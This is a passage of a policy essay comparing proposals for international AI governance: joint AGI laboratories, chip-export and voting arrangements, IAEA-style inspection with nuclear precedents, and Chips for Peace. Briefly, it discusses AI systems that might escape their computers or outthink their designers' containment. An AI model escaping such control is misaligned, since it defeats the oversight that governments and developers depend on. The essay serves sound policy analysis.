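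Member countries would have to enforce the ban from the first day but wait a long time for the benefits. Miotti's draft gives them little to rely on, since its article on benefits only commits states to collaborate in good faith on distributing them. A member outside the laboratory also couldn't tell whether there was nothing to share yet or the insiders were keeping it. Withholding discoveries would be a poor way to discipline members, because a cure for a disease is hard to withhold once doctors know about it, and few governments would want to try. The project would therefore have to rely mainly on the chip embargo to keep members in line.

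A multinational project might also fail to keep its work secret. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which the American military kept secret although some 130,000 people worked on it. But Belfield notes that perhaps its most important Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship. A multinational laboratory would need to recruit many people whose governments might ask them to pass on its secrets.

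### The ban first and the laboratory later

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, puts the steps in a different order. In the first phase, countries would pass national measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. The second phase would set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures, and it also includes the joint laboratory, called GUARD. Humanity would develop the science for transformative AI under human control only in the third phase.

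A member would take on the duty before there was a laboratory to share in. At first, the member's main benefit would be safety from other countries' AI. It would enjoy that safety whether or not it fulfilled its duty, as in the example of the three states and the dangerous buyer.

The duties are also harder to check than a limit on compute. Countries would license large models and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from the computers they run on. An inspector can count chips from the outside, but would need to know a good deal about a company's research to tell whether its AI was improving another AI. National regulators would do most of the checking, and could stop training runs and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. A regulator might rarely use those powers if the government it answered to favoured a particular company.

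*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) argues for a ban on the ground that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Governments that came to believe this would need far less inducement to join. A government that thinks the risk is small, or expects its own engineers to manage it, would still have to be induced or pressured.

### A coalition under American control

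*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research group Forethought, starts from what the United States might accept. It models the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to own communications satellites together. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, and its first agreement was explicitly temporary. The AGI project would also begin with an interim treaty, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

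The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later. A country's standing would determine what it received.

| Status | What the country must do | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Contribute money, goods or services; train nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | Votes and profits in proportion to its investment, the right to buy frontier chips, and all that non-members in good standing receive |
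| Non-member in good standing | Train nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission; commit no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | A share of profits, paid access to released models, and trade in products that AI has developed |
| Not in good standing | Nothing further | No benefits and no AI-related trade |

The limit is a thousand times MAGIC's. A member could exceed it with permission if it accepted oversight to verify that its model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

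This plan connects access to conduct more clearly than the other plans for a joint AGI project, but it requires little of most countries. A state with no AI laboratory and no wish to attack anyone could meet both conditions without doing anything. The electricity company from the first example could keep its account even if its government never admitted an inspector or stopped a reseller. The draft does require that non-members have "verifiably" kept to the training limit, which implies some kind of inspection, but it does not specify who would carry it out.

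Major decisions, which include judging whether a non-member is in good standing and enforcing the agreement, would require two-thirds of the votes and, in one version of the plan, the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, and all countries in good standing would share 10%. Non-founding countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

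If all of this equity carried votes, the founders together would have 67%, just enough to reach the two-thirds needed to find against a country without other members' votes. If the eight allies held equal stakes, a no vote from any one of them would leave the founders short, and they would need votes from other members. The United States alone could block any decision, including a finding against a friendly country.

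Companies would get no votes for their equity, however. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass major decisions alone unless the treaty capped its voting share or kept the rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree. Members would need to settle this before signing the treaty, because otherwise one government might be able to decide alone who is in good standing.

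Forethought's proposal relies on physical controls to bind the US government. Half of the project's compute would be on American territory and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, perhaps through secret sharing, which requires a set number of holders to combine their pieces to read the whole. A US president who wanted to leave with the model would need the allies' pieces. The US might refuse a foreign kill switch, so Forethought also describes a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

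The United States might agree to such an arrangement because it would share the costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chip-making machines or to start a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely now, but expects countries to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear being left powerless.

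### Would an international project be better than the alternatives?

Forethought compares its proposed multinational project with an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project led by the UN. It wants a project that is politically feasible, has a monopoly for at least a short time, and leaves no single country in control of superintelligence. The monopoly matters because a developer without close rivals could slow down at the most dangerous point, even if only for a few months.

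An American project might achieve the monopoly, but one country would control the result. If development were left to private companies, they would keep competing. A UN project would represent more of the world. Forethought concedes that the voting rules it proposes for the coalition underrepresent most of humanity, but it assumes that the United States would not accept less influence. It prefers the coalition only tentatively. It worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and too much power in one project, and has become more hesitant since first drafting the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

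Belfield makes a similar comparison for a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. He ranks three kinds of project on seven properties, where 1 is best.

| Property | Private companies | One nation | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
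| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate. The allied project ranks first on five properties but last on feasibility, the first thing Forethought looks for. Adding up the ranks would be a mistake, because the project's other strengths matter only if it can happen.

### Allies as junior partners

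Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States developed with several allies. Each ally belonged to one of three tiers, depending on how much it paid. The tier affected how much technology a country received, which contracts its companies could bid for and when it got its aircraft. The programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

The partners in the AI project would begin with a pilot of one cluster of chips and one frontier model. If it went well, they would pay for a larger cluster and repeat the process every year or two, so no country would have to commit to the whole cost at the start. People in participating countries could use the model through hosted access. Alternatively, licensed companies or agencies in each country could hold the weights and serve local customers. Inspectors would need to make sure these licensees didn't copy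 the weights or retrain the model to do something dangerous.

Chip companies would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively for a time, but the partnership would not ban private frontier models. It would pass on its older chips when the next generation arrived. Private developers could join, or build smaller models with the chips they could buy. This approach would not need MAGIC's worldwide law, but it works only while the partners control the supply of the best chips.

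Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the other members. The allies could complain or, ultimately, leave and withdraw their money, energy or chip-making equipment. The threat of leaving gives some influence to the Netherlands, which supplies chip-making equipment, and less to a member that supplies only money. It would be hard to carry out quickly, because moving a supply chain takes years. By contrast, the US government's June 2026 order that Anthropic cut off foreign users took effect at once.

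A country might have to join Belfield's separate treaty on chip exports before it could join the partnership. He sets no penalty for an ally that joins and then neglects its duties. The partnership could borrow the F-35 program's tiers and move that ally down the queue for the next model, but those tiers rewarded countries for paying and weren't designed to punish leaks.

### Pooled compute and the power to switch it off

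The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, sets out a fuller scale of penalties. It would concentrate most frontier compute, both for training models and for running them, in a few secure places under a new organisation. Member states would use the organisation's models for approved purposes on computers it could monitor, with quotas that would come to reflect population and need. Because members would depend on the organisation for both models and compute, it could withdraw either.

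A state that committed a minor violation would lose access to the most advanced models. For a more serious violation, it would lose access to all advanced models, and in the gravest cases the organisation would also reduce the state's general computing power. Heavier penalties would require more votes. These graduated penalties, which MAGIC lacks, could begin within hours.

Members could also act against the organisation or each other. About 30% of them, or six in a group of 20 states, could switch off a dangerous computing facility. Such a low threshold makes it hard for a large country's allies to protect it, but it would also let six states with an unrelated grievance shut down computers that other countries' hospitals relied on. The proposal does allow for a threshold above 50%.

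As a last resort, states with the means could attack a facility with missiles. The organisation would put its data centres far from cities to limit deaths. Under the strategy, European countries would also warn in advance that they might respond to AGI projects outside the common framework with measures such as trade restrictions and, if those failed, with strikes. These warnings are meant to push the United States and China to cooperate, but they could just as easily convince either country to build AGI faster and protect its data centres better. The proposal leaves open whether the approach would do more good than harm.

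The proposed organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled control of their coal and steel. They signed its treaty in 1951, about eleven months after the French government proposed it. Those countries had comparable industries, whereas the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and would be giving up a lead by pooling it.

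### Could the joint laboratory lose control?

Hausenloy and colleagues want to ban large training runs because nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI under control. Critics reply that this applies to an international laboratory as much as to a company. Guards and isolated computers can keep thieves out, but they may not contain a system that outthinks its designers. Exempting the laboratory from the ban also makes the limit hard to set, because governments will ask why they can't do runs just above it if those are safe, and the laboratory shouldn't do them if they are dangerous. The exemption also makes it harder to persuade countries to give up large runs, since they would be more willing to do so if nobody else could do them.

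Proponents reply that the monopoly would change how the laboratory behaves. A company that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas MAGIC would have no legal competitor. Miotti and Wasil would let it build more powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling positive evidence that this could be done safely, rather than merely a failure to find danger. Governments would also hold regular drills to check that they could stop a training run or withdraw a model quickly.

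This is a good answer to the charge that a joint laboratory would be as reckless as a company, but it does not show that the laboratory would succeed. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that experts don't yet know how to produce the evidence they ask for. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that one central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure.

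The plan depends most on the people who would judge the evidence of safety. The laboratory's researchers would want to continue their work. The world leaders would have denied their own countries the best AI for years on the promise of sharing something better. If proof of safety took too long, both groups would be tempted to accept weaker proof.

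## Could an AI agency trade benefits for inspection, as the IAEA does?

A joint AGI laboratory would ask countries to stop building frontier AI and wait for a share of what its researchers made. An inspection agency would ask for less, because companies could keep building. Countries that let inspectors into their data centres would get help, chips or trade in return. Three of OpenAI's founders proposed such an agency, modelled on the IAEA, in spring 2023 (Klein and Patrick, 2024).

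The IAEA has spent almost seventy years promoting nuclear technology and checking that governments do not use it to make bombs. The agency's own aid has been too small to hold a determined government to its promises. Countries that sell reactors and fuel have had more influence, because they can refuse to supply a buyer that won't accept inspection.

### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

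In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their stockpiled fissile uranium and plutonium to an international agency. The agency would put the material to peaceful use, leaving less for bombs. *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* describes the plan as a grand bargain in which countries accepted oversight in exchange for technology and expertise. The plan was also a Cold War strategy to strengthen American leadership and contain Soviet influence.

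The IAEA opened in 1957. Its statute requires it to promote atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. A government that wants help with a project explains what the project is for. The agency may send specialists to examine the site, and its Board of Governors considers the plan. The agency or another member supplies the equipment. The recipient then accepts inspection of what it has received and shares the scientific results.

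The IAEA cannot attach political, economic or military conditions to its help if they are incompatible with its statute, so it could not ask for UN votes or access for American forces, two of the demands on the Carnegie Endowment's list for AI. A country that donates fissile material also cannot choose which project will use it. The same rule for a pool of AI chips would stop donors from favouring friendly countries, although some would then donate less.

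The IAEA's bank of material never became the world's main nuclear supplier. Countries selling reactors preferred to deal with buyers directly, and the agency applied safeguards to those deals when the parties asked.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, made the bargain much broader. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967, but they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to share it. Members may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material involved will be under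 safeguards.

Suppose a country has one reactor that the agency helped to supply and another that it built alone. Under the statute alone, inspectors may visit only the assisted reactor, unless the country invites them to the other. Under the NPT, they may check the material in both. An AI agency would also have to choose between inspecting only the chips it had supplied and inspecting all of a country's chips. If it inspected only the chips it had supplied, a government could use those for its hospitals and do its secret work on chips from elsewhere.

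### What the agency can take back

If inspectors find that a state has broken its undertakings, they report to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to put matters right and informs all the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Fisher and Mayhew (2023) list what can follow if the state does not comply:

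- The Board can reduce or suspend assistance from the agency or from another member.
- It can call for the return of materials and equipment.
- The agency can suspend the state's rights and privileges as a member.

Cutting assistance takes a simple majority of the IAEA's Board, which would be 18 votes if all 35 members voted. Suspending membership rights takes two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference, where every member has one vote. Thirteen of the Board's seats go to the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology in the world or in their region. An AI agency with a similar rule would reserve seats for the United States and China, which have the most technology to supply but would also have the most to conceal from inspectors.

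The IAEA's Board can call for the return of nuclear materials, but a government that has decided to build a bomb is unlikely to send its uranium back. A state that leaves the agency must still legally accept the inspections in its project agreements, but the agency would have to rely on others to make it comply.

Fisher and Mayhew also point out that the IAEA statute does not define non-compliance. The Board can therefore overlook a clerical error, but also a serious breach by a friendly state. An AI agency would need to settle many such questions before its first inspection, such as whether a training run is a breach if it exceeds the limit by 2%, or if it stays below the limit but continues from an earlier model. Panda (2026) calls such definitions "really annoying (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)*, which draws lessons for AI from the verification of nuclear agreements.

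### Iran's 55 projects

In December 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for continuing to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, taken much further, material for a bomb. The resolution also limited the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agricultural, medical, safety or other humanitarian purposes, and to projects related to light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor.

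The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) reviews the projects one at a time.

| Decision | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 33 | Cancer treatment, tests for foot-and-mouth disease, safety at the Bushehr power plant |
| Judge each activity separately | 12 | General training in nuclear science |
| Stop | 10 | Planning for future nuclear power, a new nuclear technology centre, treating cable and wire with radiation |

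The Board approved the cuts on 8 March 2007, eleven weeks after the resolution, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007) counted 22 suspended projects, including the 12 that could partly continue.

To its credit, the agency made selective cuts that did not deprive Iranian cancer patients of treatment over a dispute about centrifuges. An AI agency with separate accounts for each user could likewise stop a government's research laboratory from using a model while letting its hospitals keep access. But a penalty that spares nearly everything people value is unlikely to change a government's mind. Iran insisted that the cuts would not affect its enrichment work, which was plausible because most of the projects, both cancelled and surviving, had little to do with enrichment.

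The agency made the cuts on the basis of the Security Council's resolution, according to its report. That resolution could pass only if none of the five countries with a veto voted against it. Even so, in January 2007 Dawn's *IAEA suspends N-aid projects in Iran* (2007) reported a dispute within the agency, in which Western governments wanted to cut many of the projects and a bloc of developing countries, including Iran, was resisting. Those countries had their own interest in resisting, because technical cooperation is much of what they get from the agency and a precedent for cutting one member's projects could later apply to theirs.

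Stronger pressure had to come from outside the IAEA, which inspects and weighs evidence but depends on the Security Council and powerful states for enforcement (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Economic sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which took effect in 2016. Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions. This was also a trade of benefits for inspection, but the benefit was access to much of the world economy rather than help with groundwater studies.

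The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and required too little inspection, which its defenders denied. Iran began to exceed the deal's enrichment limits the next year. Inspectors could report on what Iran did with its centrifuges, but they could not make the United States keep providing sanctions relief. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage therefore thinks that such an agency may be necessary for AI but would not be enough to resolve the geopolitical disputes.

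### A state that left and a state that never joined

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When inspectors began work in 1992, their measurements did not match the amount of plutonium North Korea had declared making. North Korea refused them access to two sites that might have explained the difference. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board suspended all its technical assistance to North Korea except medical aid. Three days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency.

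The United States then offered a larger benefit. Under an October 1994 deal, North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme and receive fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that only one day remained, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

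The IAEA had little to take away from North Korea, which had built its plutonium-producing reactor itself. Members of an AI agency might find it even easier to leave. A government could accept inspection while its engineers learned from foreign experts and it imported chips for its data centres, then withdraw and keep the knowledge and the chips. Its agreement with the agency could require it to return the chips, but this would be about as hard to enforce as the recall of uranium. With hosted access instead of imported chips, a departing member would have nothing to return.

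India never joined the NPT. For its first nuclear test, in 1974, it used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

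In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its restrictions on nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and its uninspected military reactors. Supporters of the waiver could say that inspectors would now see more of India's programme than before. Critics could reply that other countries had given up the bomb to get the right to this trade. Pakistan, which had also built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, soon wanted the same exemption.

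*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed agreement on superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It, cites India and North Korea as states that got nuclear weapons despite the NPT. They got them in different ways, so an AI agency would need different safeguards. To prevent a repeat of the North Korean case, it would need to offer benefits that end when membership does. The Indian case is harder to prevent, because the suppliers themselves changed the rule for a large country whose friendship they wanted. A government that exports chips would be tempted to do the same for any big market or useful ally.

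### Does peaceful help spread the bomb?

Helping a country with civilian technology may also help it build a weapon. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) with data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced military threats. This held even for help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann also used short histories of India and South Africa to show how the help had contributed.

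In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that, since 1972, countries receiving IAEA technical cooperation related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel) had been more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This complicates the case for copying the agency, since its projects come with promises of peaceful use.

Both studies concern a rare event, so a large relative effect could still be a small absolute one. Suppose one country in a hundred would start a weapons programme in a given decade without help. If help tripled the risk, three assisted countries in a hundred would start one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage those three could do.

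Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civil reactors and training first. Researchers can allow for visible differences such as wealth or hostile neighbours, but not for a secret intention. Counting agreements also gives the same weight to those that lead to large deliveries as to those that lead to almost nothing.

Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such a programme gives a country technical skill, but it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to notice. Sanctions also become more damaging, because the country depends on foreign fuel and parts. Miller studied energy programmes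 rather than cooperation agreements or IAEA projects, so his result does not directly refute the other two.

The three studies suggest that the kind of help matters more than the amount. Help that builds independent skill is risky, but a supplier has some control over a recipient that continues to depend on it. For AI, sharing training methods or large clusters of chips resembles fuel-cycle assistance because the recipient can use them to develop its own models. Giving a tax office an account to use a frontier model, by contrast, teaches its staff very little about training one.

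### Three AI versions of the bargain

In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) cite Fuhrmann's study and Brown and Kaplow's, and ask what AI policy can learn from an agency that both promotes and controls a technology. Such an agency for AI might help poor countries use AI in medicine and also set safety standards for large developers. Giving one agency both jobs does not make either conditional on the other. Unless its rules prevented this, the agency could run a generous training programme in a country that refused every inspector. It might also be reluctant to criticise a country whose projects it wanted to publicise.

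In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a firmer link between benefits and inspection. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (countries or territories with their own laws) rather than companies or individual models. Each government would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's system met international standards. The proposal covers only civilian AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the proposal's suggested threshold for regulation as 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure at which MAGIC would have banned private training altogether.

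Trade would give countries an incentive to seek certification. Certified countries could ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export specialised chips to such countries. The organisation could make both bans a requirement for certification. Countries would then have to help enforce the rules against others to keep their certificates, which would reduce free-riding. The aviation, shipping and financial-crime bodies that Trager and colleagues drew on already judge national systems in somewhat similar ways.

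Under certification, the country of ten million whose customs office never inspected a shipment would face a much heavier penalty than losing a few training courses. Its car-parts makers could lose their export markets if they used AI developed at home, so they would press the government to fix its customs office. But a customs officer in the importing country cannot tell by looking at a brake disc whether an uncertified model helped to design it, so the ban would rely on company records and supplier audits. It would also be hard to apply to a large exporter. If the United States lost its certificate, its trading partners would have to choose between refusing a great many American products and ignoring their own rule.

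Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that resembles the IAEA more closely. It would promote research, access and benefit-sharing, develop safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. He expects it to grow in stages out of the network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models:

1. The institutes would test frontier models.
2. Their network would become stronger and more organised.
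3. Governments would agree on safeguards at the international AI summits.
4. The agency would begin to monitor compliance.
5. It would try out audits and inspections of data centres.

Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT, only countries that complied with the AI agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Under Chips for Peace, a related proposal for allied countries, governments would likewise let a domestic company build up a very large cluster only if it submitted to regulation.

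Belfield thinks the chip supply would be easier to control than nuclear trade. The dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies. He also accepts that chips would lose much of their value, both as an inducement and as something to inspect, if developers found ways to reach the frontier with much less compute or to spread a training run over many small sites.

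| Scheme | What a country receives | Whom the agency checks | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dual mandate alone | Help with using AI | AI developers or governments | Nothing, unless the agency's rules add a penalty |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade in products that involve AI, and specialised chips | National regulators | Certified countries restrict trade |
| Belfield's agency with the chip agreement | Advanced chips, along with shared research and access | Governments at first, data centres later | Suppliers stop selling it advanced chips |

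Both Trager et al. and Belfield link benefits to inspection. Trager et al.'s certification scheme could work with auditors who read laws, interview regulators and look at case files. Belfield's agency would eventually send inspectors into data centres, where they would learn more, but companies would have to reveal more. Neither link would have much effect on a country that makes its own chips and sells mainly to its domestic market.

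### Which inspection methods carry over to data centres?

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026). An AI agency might begin with far fewer sites, since Belfield estimates that oversight could focus on five to ten large companies, but its inspectors would still have to know what to look for.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. In judging them, Krawec considers technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between countries, political support and the time required. The paper discusses three tools in detail.

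| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility, according to Krawec | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A shared collection of model releases, patents, company statements and chip shipments | High | Gaps in what is public |
| Voluntary reporting | Extra disclosures by developers on compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium | Developers must be willing |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | A confidential list of chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment at each data centre | Low for now | No body has the power to demand it |

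Much of this work is unglamorous, such as maintaining the IAEA's database of public information. Software searches for nuclear keywords in news, scientific papers, official publications and social media, and adds new items twice a day. It labels each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and ranks items by apparent relevance. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the labels. A research group could build a similar database for tracking AI development without permission from any government or company.

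The database is the easiest of the three to build because nobody has to consent to it, but for the same reason it is the least likely to reveal something that a government has hidden well. Voluntary reports mainly help honest developers show that they are honest. Inspectors would learn the most from the equipment list, but only a body with legal authority could insist on it. Krawec proposes comparing several sources, as the IAEA does. If a company declares 10,000 chips and shipping records suggest 30,000, inspectors know where to look next. Satellite pictures and heat measurements could also help, since a large data centre uses a great deal of power and gives off most of it as heat.

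Nuclear accounting works because diverted uranium is missing from where it should be. But an operator can use chips for a forbidden training run without moving them, so counting them would not reveal the violation. The agency would need to check what the chips had been used for as well as where they were.

Inspection looks possible for very large runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield says governments have tended to apply extra scrutiny, would occupy a data centre's 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for nearly five months if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Using only a tenth of the chips would make the run less conspicuous, but it would take about four years. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports and send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would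 learn that the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the equipment matched the reports.

These methods would be much less useful against smaller violations. Copying a model's weights takes very little computing, and running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Counting chips also would not reveal whether a government was using a permitted model to plan cyberattacks.

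Inspectors could test the models themselves, but nuclear practice offers little help with this. A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and another laboratory should get nearly the same answer. Scholefield and colleagues describe AI model testing as an immature science, in which a small change in the wording of a question can noticeably change the result. They also quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests could not certify a system as safe. A failed test can still justify a closer look, but it is a weaker basis for cutting off a country's chips, because the country can dispute what the result means.

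The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power a promising target for verification because inspectors can measure it and a few suppliers and sites account for much of it. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, is more cautious. He contrasts AI with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A training cluster is easier to find than a fermenter, but Daley thinks it fits awkwardly into the older arms-control categories. The same cluster can serve a drug company and an army on the same day, and the drug company will not want foreign inspectors to see its work.

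How soon inspections could begin depends on the rule being checked. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Panda recommends doing the technical work before the politics look promising, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. If governments waited for a treaty before designing the equipment, they might go years without a reliable way to check its rules.

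An AI agency would also have to decide whether to inspect the leading powers. The NPT does not require its five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. If an AI agreement made the same exception for the United States and China, it would leave out about 82% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate, and inspectors would spend most of their time in countries that could not train a frontier model. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

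## Could allies trade chips and model access for regulation and export controls?

An inspection agency for AI would need the consent of the strongest countries, but a group of allies could start without a worldwide agreement because they make most of the advanced chips and can decide who buys them. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use this control over the chip supply to draw other countries into common safety rules. Most states willing to accept all of the proposal's terms could join.

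### Three commitments

Members would first agree to regulate frontier AI at home. The shared rules would cover only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or an AI agent that its operators can't control. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If they found significant ones, the shared rules would determine whether and how they could release the model. Otherwise, only the member's own law would apply. O'Keefe expects ordinary safeguards and police work to be enough in many cases. Governments would find developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud compute, so regulators might never contact a start-up training a small model.

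The second commitment, benefit-sharing, would require the countries that stood to gain most from AI to pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South. O'Keefe thinks these programmes would have to be ambitious, partly because China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions.

Under the third commitment, non-proliferation, members would try to stop non-members from building, buying or stealing high-risk models. They would require developers to protect their weights, coordinate export controls and perhaps build limits into the chips they sell abroad. O'Keefe's template for the early years is COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. The controls now aimed at chips and chip-making machines could later extend to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

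The commitments are meant to support one another. A country that passes a strict testing law may lose developers to a neighbour that has none, leaving it poorer without being any safer. Export controls reduce that risk, because the developers could not get enough chips in the neighbouring country. But the controls reduce members' sales, and the testing law costs them money, so benefit-sharing compensates them for both. If the suppliers dropped benefit-sharing, everyone else would see the export controls as a way for rich countries to protect their lead.

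The countries supplying chips and model access also have to regulate AI themselves. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student's comment on the plan in JOLT Digest, noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law and relied heavily on companies to regulate themselves. O'Keefe says his plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. He worries that governments will regulate a national champion too lightly for security reasons, or build their own frontier systems and be reluctant to regulate them.

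### Three ways to catch a member, and one penalty

O'Keefe doesn't expect states to let an international regulator govern their AI companies directly. An intergovernmental organisation would publish standards that the members had negotiated, and each member would write them into its own law. He suggests three ways to find out whether a member had done so:

1. Experts from the organisation could inspect or evaluate the member, as the IAEA's do.
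2. Members could assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.
3. The most influential members, such as the United States, could use intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement, including outside their own borders.

These methods would work differently in the country of ten million whose customs office never inspected a shipment. The organisation's experts would soon notice the lack of inspections, if the country granted them visas. Officials from a neighbouring country would notice too, but might be lenient if their own customs office was no better. American intelligence could trace the resold chips without anyone's permission. The US government would then decide whether to tell the other members, few of which could investigate the United States in the same way.

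A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. That is a reasonable response to a government that has hidden a huge training run, but it seems excessive for lax customs enforcement. O'Keefe proposes no smaller penalty and no voting rule for expulsion, so members would probably let minor failures pass. Expulsion would also release the country from its obligations and end inspections there, so the remaining members would know less about what it was doing.

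### What a defector could keep

Expulsion is a weaker threat to a country that has already received what it wanted. O'Keefe warns that a state might defect "but still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights, and so undermine non-proliferation. He thinks the whole plan may depend on finding benefits that a country would lose if it defected.

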